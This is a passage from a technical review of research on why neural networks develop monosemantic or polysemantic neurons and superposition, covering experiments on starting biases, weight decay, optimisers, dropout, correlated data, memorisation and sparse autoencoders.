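Specialised groups of neurons appeared under narrower conditions in Johnston and Fusi (2026), *When and why modular representations emerge*, which studied complex behaviours, including tasks in which the right response depends on the context. Groups emerged to support such behaviour only when the network's input was low-dimensional, meaning that it varied along few independent directions. They did not require constraints on which neurons could connect. Johnston and Fusi also describe a less visible kind of specialisation, in which the groups are sets of directions at right angles to one another instead of sets of neurons.

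### Networks without an energy cost

Ordinary training includes some of these constraints. ReLUs keep activations from being negative, and weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights, resembles the theory's penalty on weights. But training rarely includes the theory's penalty on activity, which is what discourages a high baseline.

Weight decay can't fully replace an activity penalty. Dorrell and colleagues prove that, for activations of a given size, the weight penalty is lowest when the variables' directions are at right angles. Giving each variable its own neurons meets this condition, but so does any rotation of that arrangement, so weight decay can favour separate directions without favouring separate neurons. In the linear networks of Whittington and colleagues, the neurons stayed mixed when the activity penalty was removed, even though the other two penalties remained.

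The range condition therefore gives no reason to expect monosemantic neurons in a network trained without a penalty on activity, even if every combination of features occurs in the data. The condition is more useful for deciding how to change the training. Penalizing squared activations in a ReLU layer should favour separate neurons for features whose extreme values occur in all combinations. Non-negative contrastive learning applies one of these two constraints by training representations that can't contain negative numbers.

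Even with the full set of constraints, the theorem of Dorrell and colleagues doesn't cover layers in superposition, because it requires more neurons than variables.

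## Experiments on initialisation, optimiser and width

The model of incidental polysemanticity has no activation function in its middle layer, and its training examples contain only one feature each. Jermyn and colleagues studied a more ordinary network, varying its learning rate, initial biases and number of neurons. They looked for ways to make the neurons more monosemantic without raising the loss.

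### Recovering 512 features from 64 numbers

Each training example starts as a list f of 512 feature values. A feature is present with probability 1/64 and then takes a random value between 0 and 1, so an average example contains eight features. A fixed random matrix P compresses the list to 64 numbers, which are all that the network receives:

h = ReLU(L₁Pf + b)

y = L₂h

Training adjusts the matrices L₁ and L₂ and the biases b. In the main task, called the feature decoder, the output y should equal f. In the re-projector task, y should equal Qf, where Q is another fixed random matrix that compresses f to 64 numbers. In the absolute-value task, features can be negative, and the network has to return their absolute values.

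Because the features are compressed before they reach the network, the hidden layer h can have any number of neurons. With 1,024, it has two for every feature, so a shortage of neurons can't explain why some are polysemantic. The input still has fewer dimensions than there are features, so anything the network extracts from it contains interference.

### Similar losses, different neurons

Jermyn and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 neurons on the decoder task at several learning rates, with biases that started near zero. All the networks reached about the same loss. At low rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of those responded to the majority of the 512 features. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999, just below the threshold for monosemanticity. In total,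 513 neurons were monosemantic, about half of the layer.

Every batch contained new examples, so the networks can't have differed in how much of the data they had memorised. Their losses may have differed slightly, however. The main text describes them as the same, but the caption of the opening figure describes a slightly lower loss at higher learning rates. The polysemantic networks may therefore have found slightly worse solutions.

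The pattern was similar when some features were much more common than others. In those runs, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising long after the loss had levelled off. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the network was still learning the rarest features, which hardly affect the loss.

It is unclear why larger steps lead to more monosemantic neurons. All the networks used LAMB, a variant of the Adam optimiser designed for large batches, so the effect might differ with another optimiser.

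### Negative bias as a filter

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had small positive biases. A neuron with a negative bias outputs zero until its weighted input passes a threshold, which can block interference.

A rough calculation shows how high the threshold needs to be. Suppose a neuron reads one feature along that feature's own direction in the input, and all directions have length 1. The squared overlap of two random directions in 64 dimensions is 1/64 on average, and the average square of a feature's value is 1/64 × 1/3, or 1/192. The typical interference from the other 511 features is then √(511 × 1/64 × 1/192), or about 0.20, so a bias of −0.4 would block nearly all of it.

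In one of the trained networks, features represented by monosemantic neurons registered only above a strength of about 0.4. This threshold was about 0.3 in a network trained on features a quarter as common, for which the same calculation gives typical interference of 0.10.

The filter also removes weak features that are present. This can still lower the loss, because a weak signal is more likely to be interference. A second neuron for the same feature improves the estimate by adding a second bend to the line that relates the feature's strength to the output, since each ReLU can add only one. In the first network, the output for a feature with two neurons stayed near zero up to a strength of about 0.4, rose steeply until about 0.8 and then followed the true value closely.

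### Starting with negative biases

Jermyn and colleagues then tried to produce monosemantic neurons by shifting all the starting biases by −1 to make them negative. At the start of training, the typical input to a neuron is about √ε, where ε is the frequency of a feature. Here the input is about 0.125, far too small to overcome the bias, so no neuron fires, the gradient is zero and training can't begin.

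Weight decay on the biases alone got training started by gradually moving them towards zero until some neurons fired. The decay was switched off for the second half of training so that the finished network would be at a minimum of the original loss.

With this procedure, networks at every learning rate became highly monosemantic, and their losses were about the same as before or slightly lower. The starting bias made little difference as long as it was below about −√ε. In that range, 30 to 50 per cent of the neurons were monosemantic, which is 0.6 to 1 monosemantic neurons per feature. The number dropped quickly at starting biases closer to zero. Networks with GeLUs were more sensitive to the starting bias, and their monosemanticity peaked sharply at a bias of about −1.

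The procedure probably works because a neuron with a very negative bias fires only for the inputs that excite it most. It then learns only from those inputs, which strengthens its connection to whatever feature they share. Jermyn and colleagues don't test this explanation. They say more generally that the method uses path dependence, meaning that the result of training depends on the route it takes.

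A penalty on the absolute values of the activations, at its best strength, produced about as many monosemantic neurons as the negative biases did. The penalty changes the loss, so a strong one makes the network worse at its task, whereas the biases change only the starting point. In the model of incidental polysemanticity, this penalty preserves opposed pairs, but such pairs can't form here because of the ReLU.

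### The neurons that stay polysemantic

Even the most monosemantic networks had some polysemantic neurons. With 64 input dimensions, each network had exactly 65 neurons with positive biases. With 32 and 128 input dimensions, the numbers were 33 and 130.

Jermyn and colleagues found that these neurons together pass on a weak copy of every feature, which raises each output slightly in proportion to the feature's strength. This corrects an error of the monosemantic neurons, which return zero for a weak signal even though there is always some chance that the feature is present.

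Together, these neurons map features to outputs in a way that is close to a projection onto 64 of the 512 dimensions. Such a projection returns 64/512, or 0.125, of a feature's strength on average, which fits the measured values of 0.09 to 0.16 for most features. The positive biases keep the neurons in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged. Since the input has only 64 dimensions, more neurons would add nothing to the map. Jermyn and colleagues don't know why there is usually one more neuron than there are input dimensions.

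These neurons are polysemantic because their task involves all the features at once, so using a separate neuron for each feature would prevent them from doing it. The runs with low learning rates produced much more polysemantic networks, which remain unexplained.

### More neurons than features

Wider networks had more monosemantic neurons. This matches the model of incidental polysemanticity, in which the expected number of shared neurons is n²/(4m) for n features and m neurons. The proportion of neurons that were monosemantic was highest with one neuron per feature, although longer training might have raised it in the widest networks.

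With 16 to 128 neurons, the negative starting biases made no visible difference to the loss. With 256, 384 and 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks had a slightly higher loss, and with more than 512, a slightly lower one. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemanticity is a response to having too few neurons. They also write that their method increases monosemanticity without increasing the loss, even with fewer neurons than features, but their results for 256 and 384 neurons show a slight increase.

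Extra neurons require extra computation. Removing connections at random can offset this, but even moderate removal raised the loss so much that a narrower, fully connected network did better for the same computation.

### Where the method fails

The decoder networks gradually lost their monosemantic neurons as features became more common. The decline began at a feature frequency of about 1/32, when an average example contained 16 features. At around 128 features per example, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons were left.

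Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse lists from a few measurements, suggests why. Exact recovery requires at least on the order of Nε log(1/ε) input dimensions, where N is the number of features and ε is their frequency. At a frequency of 1/32, this expression is about 55, close to the 64 dimensions available. The theory doesn't specify the constant factor, so the close match could be a coincidence.

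The network learned very rare features so slowly that the biases had decayed before it had assigned neurons to them. Slowing the decay restored many of the monosemantic neurons but required longer training.

The re-projector task gave much the same results as the decoder task. In the absolute-value task, the more monosemantic networks had a clearly lower loss, but training often failed to find them. Several networks with 2,048 neurons remained largely polysemantic even though their biases started at −1. A higher learning rate or slower decay of the biases helped. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that this task takes longer to learn, so that fast decay moves the biases through the useful range too quickly.

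### Are the solutions separate basins?

Jermyn and colleagues argue indirectly that the polysemantic and monosemantic solutions lie in separate basins. If a path of equal loss connected the two solutions, the researchers would expect training to drift along it after the loss levelled off. In most runs, the number of monosemantic neurons stabilised instead.

This is weak evidence, because a network could stay where it was even if a flat path led away from it. The loss has no slope along such a path, so only random differences between batches would move the weights. With about 8,000 examples per batch at this width, those differences were small, and the learning rate fell towards zero during training. In some runs the number of monosemantic neurons did keep changing, although the late learning of rare features may explain that.

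A more direct test would be to match up the neurons of two trained networks, move the weights gradually from one network to the other and measure the loss along the way. The paper reports no such test. Even if the loss rose along the straight line, a curved path could still keep it low. The main result doesn't depend on whether such a path exists, because it needs only two networks with similar losses and different neurons.

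### Weight decay and the number of features represented

Jermyn and colleagues used weight decay only on the biases and only for a while. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, applied it to the feature directions throughout training. They used the compressing network of Elhage and colleagues, mostly with 1,000 features of unequal frequency and 10 to 100 dimensions. An average example contained one feature. Besides the usual step of the optimiser, each direction changed by

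−ηγWᵢ if γ ≥ 0

−ηγWᵢ(1/‖Wᵢ‖ − 1) if γ < 0

where η is the learning rate and γ the strength of the decay. The first rule shortens every direction. With a negative γ, the second rule pushes every direction towards length 1, whether it was shorter or longer before.

A calculation for a single feature shows why decay removes rare features. Suppose the feature is present with probability p, with a value between 0 and 2, and nothing interferes with it. Under plain gradient descent, the length s of its direction changes at the rate

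ds/dt = (16/3)ps(1 − s²) − γs

The loss lengthens the direction in proportion to p, while the decay shortens it regardless of p. If p is below 3γ/16, the decay is always stronger and the direction shrinks to zero. Liu and colleagues used a form of Adam, which rescales the gradients, so this exact threshold doesn't apply to their networks.

In these experiments, the lengths of the feature directions fell into two groups, and a feature counted as represented if its direction was longer than 1/2. The networks represented nearly all the features when γ was negative, and about as many features as they had dimensions when γ was large and positive. This held for many distributions of feature frequency. Very strong decay also removed features that would have fitted without interference.

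The experiment with different learning rates revealed several equally good solutions, but here, of two networks with the same number of dimensions, the one with more superposition had the lower loss. Weight decay penalises large weights until the end of training, so it changes which solution the network settles on. The researchers measured how features share dimensions, but not how individual neurons respond.

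Width alone can change how many features a network represents. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same type of network on 10,000 equally common and equally important features, with an average of 50 present at a time. In narrow networks, some features had directions of ordinary length and others had directions of almost zero length. Since nothing in the data distinguished the features, the starting weights and randomness in training must have determined which ones the network represented.

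Wider networks represented more features, up to a critical width at which they represented all of them. This width grows roughly as E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number present at a time. The condition from compressed sensing has the same form. For 1,000 features with one present at a time, the expression is about 7, which is less than the width of the narrowest network in the weight-decay experiments. This may be why representing more features lowered the loss in those experiments, although Guo and colleagues also found that unequal feature frequencies raise the critical width.

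Liu and colleagues expect weight decay to suppress superposition in language models too, but they didn't train language models with different amounts of weight decay. Instead, they examined the final matrix of existing models, which turns activations into scores for each token (a word or part of a word). Treating tokens as features, they found strong superposition in four families of models without any weight growth. They suggest the loss function of language models may be responsible. Shi and colleagues caution that these measurements support one interpretation of the final matrix and don't identify a mechanism in the rest of the network.

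### How Adam can make axes special

The optimiser can also affect whether features line up with axes. The residual stream of a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, is a list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Like word embeddings, it should have no privileged basis, since the surrounding weights can undo any rotation. In practice, a few of its dimensions have values up to 20 times as large as those of any other dimension.

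Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause of outlier activations in a model with 200 million parameters. A typical layer had outliers in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 dimensions. They calculated the kurtosis of the activations for each token. If the features point in random directions, the activations should be roughly normally distributed, with a kurtosis of 3. The measured values were far higher, and rotating the activations lowered the kurtosis to almost exactly 3.

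They first tested whether the outliers came from layer normalisation, which treats the axes slightly differently from other directions. The outliers remained when they replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike. Next they tested whether the cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Rotating the finished model hardly changed its loss, so the model didn't need those particular axes. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, and the outliers disappeared from the stream, but they were still visible along the axes used inside the layers. When every connection to the stream had a different rotation, the outliers nearly vanished along the layers' axes too.

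The main remaining explanation was Adam, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's own gradients. Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 4). Plain gradient descent moves them in the proportion 3 to 4, whereas Adam's first step moves both by the same amount. If the axes are rotated so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves exactly along the gradient. Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam therefore takes a path that depends on the choice of axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally attributed the effect to Adam after ruling out the other candidates, but said that a mechanism they hadn't identified could also be involved.

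In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, whose updates don't depend on the choice of axes. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 3 with SGD.

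This is good evidence that Adam caused the outliers in that model. Later work on compressing models also suggests that the optimiser causes outliers. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) proposes a version of Adam that calculates its averages in a rotated basis to prevent them, and *S2D* (2026) reviews several studies and concludes that the optimiser produces the extreme values and that they can be avoided.

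However, a high kurtosis doesn't mean that the axes are monosemantic, because a dimension that is large for nearly every token would raise it without representing a recognisable feature. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders line up with the outlier dimensions, but they don't present it. In the hidden layers between reads and writes, the activation function already makes the neurons' axes special, whatever the optimiser.

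Optimisers may also differ in how much they reuse structure. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), small transformers trained with SGD learned shared representations for related parts of an artificial task, while those trained with Adam or Muon, a newer optimiser, seemed not to. With a different loss function, neither SGD nor Muon appeared to produce them. The comparison didn't count polysemantic neurons, so it is only indirect evidence.

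### Dropout

Dropout is a training method that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. If it switches off half of them, a feature represented by one neuron is lost half of the time, while a feature spread over four neurons is lost completely only one time in 16. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argue for this reason that dropout favours polysemantic codes, which can recover the missing information. Spreading a feature doesn't by itself require mixing it with others, since four neurons could all be dedicated to it. But a small layer doesn't have enough neurons to do this for every feature.

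*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that dropout reduced superposition in small networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons, although the preceding argument might suggest an increase. The networks had to determine whether each of three separate groups of four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. More dropout steadily reduced the estimated number of features, by up to half, and narrow networks lost the most. The proposed explanation is that the copies of each feature use up capacity, so the network drops the less important features. If this is right, dropout makes neurons more polysemantic while reducing superposition. The experiment tested only the effect on superposition, because it counted features but not the meanings of each neuron.

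### How much of this applies to language models

Two networks with nearly equal loss and very different neurons are enough to show that the loss doesn't determine the representation. Jermyn and colleagues provide such a pair for neurons, and the comparison of Adam with SGD provides one for the axes of a small language model. Neither result can be used to estimate how many neurons of a large language model would become monosemantic if its developers changed the learning rate or the starting biases. The largest effects in the decoder task occurred with more neurons than features, whereas a language model probably has far fewer neurons than features.

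Some evidence also suggests that training choices matter less in large models. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes findings that large models with different random starting weights, and sometimes different widths or training data, tend to learn similar representations. It lists exactly how they are similar as an open problem, because researchers use several measures of similarity that capture different things. Some of these measures compare which inputs lie close together in a layer. Rotating the layer's activations leaves those distances unchanged, so two models could match perfectly on such a measure even if one had monosemantic neurons and the other had none.

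## Experiments on the training data

In Elhage and colleagues' phase diagram, making features rarer is enough to move a network from dedicated dimensions to shared ones. Besides sparsity, data also vary in how features correlate. Most of the toy networks so far learned from features that occurred independently, which is unrealistic for text. A text that mentions December, for example, is more likely than others to mention Christmas.

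### Words that occur together

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the compressing network of Elhage and colleagues on words from Wikipedia articles instead of artificial numbers. They removed common words such as prepositions and treated each of the 10,000 most frequent remaining words as a feature. For each example, they combined 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and set a word's feature to 1 if the word appeared in them and 0 otherwise. This gave them 1.6 million training examples with realistic correlations and a complete list of features.

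The network's output for feature i is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the feature's own signal and the sum is interference. If features are independent, interference carries no information about whether feature i is present, so the network can do no better than keep the interference small or block it with the ReLU. If features are correlated, the other words in a text are evidence about feature i, and interference can move the output towards the right answer. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

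A small calculation, not in the paper, shows when sharing a dimension helps. Two words, A and B, share one dimension, and there is no bias. Each word appears in a fraction p of the texts, and they appear together in a fraction q.

If the words have the directions 1 and −1, they cancel when both are present. As before, this gives a squared error of 2, so the expected loss is 2q. If both words have the direction 1/√2, each output is half the sum of A and B, which is correct when both are present. When only one is present, the network returns 1/2 for each, with a total squared error of 1/2. This happens in a fraction 2(p − q) of the texts, so the expected loss is p − q.

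The shared direction is better when p − q is less than 2q, that is, when B appears in more than a third of the texts that contain A. This is the same arrangement as McGrath's "confused" regime, which arose for independent features only if they were common, but correlation makes it worthwhile for rare words too.

Weight decay further favours the shared direction because its squared weights sum to 1, compared with 2 for the opposed pair. If the loss includes γ times this sum, the threshold for q falls from p/3 to (p − γ)/3.

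Prieto and colleagues make the same argument for whole networks. A network that relies on the ReLU to block interference needs a direction of length about 1 for every word it represents, so its squared weights add up to roughly the number of words. A linear network with m dimensions does best by projecting the data onto the m directions in which they vary most, and its squared weights add up to only m. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the sum is about 10,000 for the ReLU network and 200 for the linear one. The projection is accurate only if most of the variation in the data lies in a few directions, as it often does in text.

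Liu and colleagues used independent features in their experiments, and weight decay left the rarer features without a direction. When features are correlated, a network can also reduce its weights by giving related features similar directions.

### Clusters and circles

Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 artificial features with a cyclic correlation, so that each occurred most often with its neighbours, like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network does. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposed pairs instead. Six dimensions are just enough for 12 features to form six such pairs. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own direction.

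In the networks trained on Wikipedia, words with related meanings, such as sports terms or proper names, formed clusters. The clusters were distinct with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but weight decay restored them at 800.

The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" lying towards the months they occur with. If a text contains both "December" and "Christmas", "December" raises the output for "Christmas". If a text lists all the months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, which avoids a false positive. A linear readout explained 98 per cent of the variance in the months, although no two of their directions were at right angles.

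Constructive interference and the ReLU's filtering can act on the same word. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network's output for it was close to zero. But in real texts, the network explained more than half of the variance in the word, and the surrounding words improved the output for 81 per cent of the validation examples that contained it. A negative bias kept the output at zero when related words appeared without "Beatles". Because the network relies partly on context to detect the word, it can miss a mention of the Beatles in a text about something else.

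Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles in a second collection of text and in a small transformer trained to output which words had occurred so far. They don't have a complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates.

A circle or a map inside a network can come from the task rather than from correlations in the data. In another experiment, a network received pairs of American cities and had to return the compass direction from one to the other. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated. The network still represented each city's coordinates along two internal directions, because the task is easy to solve by subtracting coordinates. Keeping only those two directions lowered accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing them lowered it to 22 per cent.

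None of these experiments measured individual neurons, and the middle layer of the word network has no privileged basis, so the results concern only the directions of features. A neuron that lined up with a shared direction might respond to "December", "Christmas" and "snow". One could say that this neuron responds to winter, just as Olah and colleagues count a neuron for dog heads facing either way as having one meaning. Correlation is therefore a poor explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things, like the one for cats and cars.

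### Chance and data

In the model of incidental polysemanticity, random starting weights determine which features share a neuron. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested how far correlations in the data can override the starting weights.

The networks received several numbers for each of k classes and had to name the class with the largest total. The middle layer had fewer than k dimensions, so the classes had to share them. The researchers trained networks on three kinds of data. In the first, all inputs were independent. In the second, each input of one class was paired with an input of another, and the two were active together. In the third, the classes formed a cycle, and neighbouring classes tended to be active together.

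For each kind of data, they trained ten networks from different random seeds. In each network, they calculated the cosine of the angle between every pair of class directions. They then correlated these cosines between every pair of networks, which gave 45 comparisons. The correlation is 1 for identical arrangements and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Classes and dimensions | Independent | Coupled pairs | Cycle |
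|---|---|---|---|
| 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 classes in 10 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 classes in 30 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

If the inputs are independent and equally common, nothing in the data distinguishes one class from another. Swapping the labels of two classes in a good arrangement gives an equally good one, so the starting weights determine which classes end up side by side. Correlations remove most of these ties. The 45 comparisons reuse the same ten networks, so they aren't independent, and the reported significance tests overstate the certainty. But the gap between 0.17 and 0.80 is far too large for this to matter.

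Adversarial attacks also suggest that the arrangements agree. These attacks are small changes to an input that make a classifier give the wrong answer, and in these networks, which changes work depends on how the class directions overlap. Attacks designed for one network succeeded against another in 5 per cent of cases for independent data, 33 per cent for coupled pairs and 98 per cent for the cycle.

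Stevinson and colleagues also compared image classifiers trained from different seeds, with a narrow layer before the output. Across four datasets, the arrangements of the classes correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 between seeds, with "cat" closer to "dog" than to unrelated classes. The agreement disappeared when they started from a model already trained on millions of other images. This model made almost no mistakes on the ten classes, and its class directions were evenly spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. They suggest that the order had come from which classes the networks confused, and that without confusion it was left to chance.

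Data and chance can therefore both shape the same network. The data determine which arrangements have a low loss, and the random starting weights determine which of these the network learns. The similarity score depends only on angles, so it doesn't show whether this conclusion also holds for neurons.

In the networks with coupled pairs, the two classes of a pair had directions at right angles, although they were active together. This seems to contradict the clusters of related words, but the difference between the tasks probably explains it. To name the class with the larger total, a network has to compare two classes that are both active, which it could not do if they had the same direction. The word network only has to return both words, so a shared direction is often good enough.

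The pattern of correlation also matters. Prieto and colleagues note that if features are correlated only in separate pairs, the data still vary in many directions. Projecting the data onto a few of those directions then puts both members of a pair at the same point, so no readout can tell them apart.

### Holding several items at once

The need to distinguish things that are active together can also affect individual neurons. Bowers and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, trained a recurrent network to hold several words at once in the same neurons. They argue that this pushes neurons towards responding to single words, because a blend of less selective patterns can be ambiguous, a problem known as the superposition catastrophe. "Superposition" here means adding up the patterns of several items, whether or not there are more features than dimensions.

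Suppose four neurons represent four words with the patterns 1100 for "cat", 0011 for "dog", 1010 for "sun" and 0101 for "map". Each pattern identifies its word when only one word is present. But "cat" and "dog" together give 1111, and so do "sun" and "map", so a later layer can't distinguish the two pairs. If each word has its own neuron, "cat" and "dog" give 1100, while "sun" and "map" give 0011.

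*Superposition Catastrophe*, a set of reading notes on the paper, lists a vocabulary of 30 words, which can form 435 pairs. According to the notes, selective neurons did not appear when the words had distributed letter codes and no blend could be ambiguous. If so, the risk of ambiguity made the neurons selective, not the recurrent architecture by itself.

Avoiding ambiguity doesn't always require a neuron for each word. With the patterns 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111, every neuron responds to three of the four words, yet all six pairs have different sums, such as 2211 and 2121. The sums become ambiguous only if activations can't exceed 1, because every pair then gives 1111. The argument for selective neurons is much stronger when activations have an upper limit. In a layer that only adds, any set of linearly independent patterns avoids ambiguity, including a rotated version of the patterns that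 give each word its own neuron.

In a follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (2015), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues suggest that short-term memory and generalisation help explain selective neurons in the cortex. The range condition of Dorrell and colleagues also predicts separate neurons when all combinations of values occur, but the reason is the extra energy that a higher baseline requires, not ambiguity.

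### From stored examples to stored features

Most toy networks in the earlier experiments received new examples at every step, so they could not memorise any. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) trained the compressing network on a fixed set of T examples and varied T. Each of the 10,000 features was present with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so an example contained ten on average. The researchers scaled every example to length 1 and mostly used networks that compressed the examples to two dimensions, so that they could plot the results.

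When the network was trained on only a few examples, the directions of the features looked disordered, but the examples' points in the middle layer formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network had therefore stored whole examples instead of features.

This works because the examples hardly overlap. Two examples with about ten features each, out of 10,000, have a feature in common only about 1 per cent of the time. They behave like features that never occur together. If the corners of the polygon are at a distance r from the centre, an example overlaps with itself by r² and with its neighbours by r² cos(360°/T). Negative biases can remove the neighbours' contribution and leave a signal of the right size if

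r² = 1 / (1 − cos(360°/T))

For 5 examples, r is 1.2, and for 30 it is 6.8. With unlimited numerical precision, two dimensions could hold any number of examples that don't overlap. In the trained networks, the distances peaked at around 30 examples, possibly because weight decay penalized longer vectors too heavily.

With about 5,000 examples or more, the picture was reversed. Five features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995.

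Between roughly 700 and 5,000 examples, neither the examples nor the features had a simple arrangement, and the loss on new examples rose to about 1.01, higher than with less data. Every example has length 1, so a network that always returned zeros would score 1, slightly better than these networks. A test loss that gets worse before it improves again is called double descent. Henighan and colleagues averaged the losses over four random datasets of each size, and also found regions of double descent with more dimensions.

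Two outside researchers repeated the experiment, and their results appear with the paper. Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes, but his middle regime ran from about 100 to 20,000 examples, with losses as high as 5,000. Neither he nor the original team could explain the discrepancy. Marius Hobbhahn found double descent with a tenth as many features, with other loss functions and with a ReLU in the middle layer.

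Jermyn also tested two explanations for when the switch to features occurs. The first was that weight decay limits how many examples the network can store. Stronger decay should then cause an earlier switch, but it made no difference. The second was that a network can recognise a feature only after seeing it in several combinations, because a feature that occurs once is indistinguishable from the other features in the same example. This explanation fitted better. Networks trained on data with very different sparsities all switched once each feature had occurred about ten times, though the match was less exact in networks with more dimensions.

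If this rule holds, a feature that occurs in 1 of 1,000 examples needs about 10,000 examples, and one that occurs in 1 of 100,000 needs about a million. Feature frequencies vary widely in real data, so a network might represent common features while still memorising examples that contain rare ones.

The toy network can learn features and memorize an example at the same time. Jermyn trained it on 30,000 examples, enough for it to learn features, and included one example five times. The network represented four features instead of five and used the remaining direction for the repeated example. Repeating an example only two or three times did not have this effect.

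Memorisation may produce polysemantic neurons, although none of these experiments counted them. The direction that stores a memorised example combines about ten features, which may have nothing in common except that they once occurred together. A neuron aligned with that direction would respond to all of them, so it would look polysemantic to anyone comparing it against a list of general features. More data would remove this mixing, but not the mixing caused by having too few dimensions.

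### When a sparse autoencoder merges features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also mix features, even though its purpose is to separate them. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello) calculates when mixing features gives lower error than separating them. The result applies to the SAE's latents, not to the neurons of the network whose activations it reconstructs.

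In the main example, the activations contain three features, A, B and C, with directions at right angles and values of 0 or 1. The SAE has only two latents. If it uses them for B and C, the error is 1 whenever A is present. It can instead merge A and B into one latent, which is active only when both are present and adds both to the output. The error is then 1 whenever exactly one of them is present.

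Merging gives the lower error if A is present in more than half of the cases where B is present.

The condition depends on how often the features occur together, not on their correlation. If all three features are independent and each is present 60 per cent of the time, merging lowers the average error from 0.60 to 0.48 even though the correlation is zero. If A and B are each present 1 per cent of the time and occur together 0.4 per cent of the time, their correlation is about 0.39, but merging raises the error from 0.010 to 0.012. The distinction matters mainly for common features, because two rare features are always strongly correlated if each is present more than half of the time that the other is.

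A limit on the number of active latents favors merging. In an SAE with only monosemantic latents, each active latent adds one feature to the output and so reduces the error by 1, while a merged latent reduces it by 2. If the SAE in the example can use only one latent at a time, merging A and B is already better when they occur together more often than B occurs entirely alone.

The researchers also trained SAEs on 20 artificial features in six dimensions, with a penalty that pushed the latents towards single features. When the latents were more monosemantic, the error was higher or more latents were active, as the theory predicts. In a smaller experiment, the latents were nearly monosemantic at the start, and training rotated them into mixtures of features as the error fell, so unlucky starting weights can't have caused the mixing. Both experiments had more features than dimensions, so the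 features overlapped. The calculation assumes no overlap, so the experiments don't test its exact thresholds.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello conclude that reducing polysemanticity without a trade-off requires changing the data, not the architecture or the optimiser. This holds only if the number of latents and the limit on how many can be active are fixed. In the three-feature example, a third latent would remove the error without any mixing if all three could be active at once.

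### Why co-occurrence has opposite effects

Frequent co-occurrence keeps features separate in some of these experiments and merges them in others. Both effects appear in the two-word calculation. As q, the fraction of texts with both words, grows, the loss of an opposed pair (2q) rises and the loss of a shared direction (p − q) falls. If each word has its own dimension, the loss is zero for any q.

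If a network has spare dimensions and nothing else in the objective rewards sharing, co-occurrence can therefore only make an opposed pair worse. The forum objection to incidental polysemanticity concerned such a network, which had empty neurons available. Merging helps only if separate representations use more of something that is limited or penalized. In the word network, this is dimensions and weights. Even with two dimensions available, a penalty of γ on the squared weights makes the shared direction better once p − q is below γ, meaning the words seldom occur apart. In an SAE, it is the number of latents and how many of them are active.

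The effect of an activity penalty depends on its form, as it did for the rotated layer. When both words are present, two separate neurons each have an activation of 1, while a single neuron along the shared direction has an activation of √2.

| What the penalty measures | Two separate neurons | One shared neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Number of active neurons | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute activations | 2 | 1.41 |
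| Sum of squared activations | 2 | 2 |

Penalising the number of active neurons therefore favours merging most strongly. The squared penalty is the same in this case with or without merging, but if activations also can't be negative, it can favour separate neurons, as in the range condition.

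## Attempts to train monosemantic networks at larger scale

Jermyn and colleagues made toy networks much more monosemantic just by changing the starting biases. Other researchers have tried to get similar results in language models and image classifiers by changing the architecture or the objective. Most of these attempts limit something, such as the number of active neurons or connections. This can remove polysemantic neurons, but it can also move the mixing somewhere the researchers' measure doesn't detect it.

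### An activation function that favours single neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in the hidden layers of transformers to

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns a layer's inputs into positive shares that add up to 1. Neuron i gets the share e^xᵢ / Σⱼ e^xⱼ, so large inputs get much larger shares than small ones. Multiplying each input by its share turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0).

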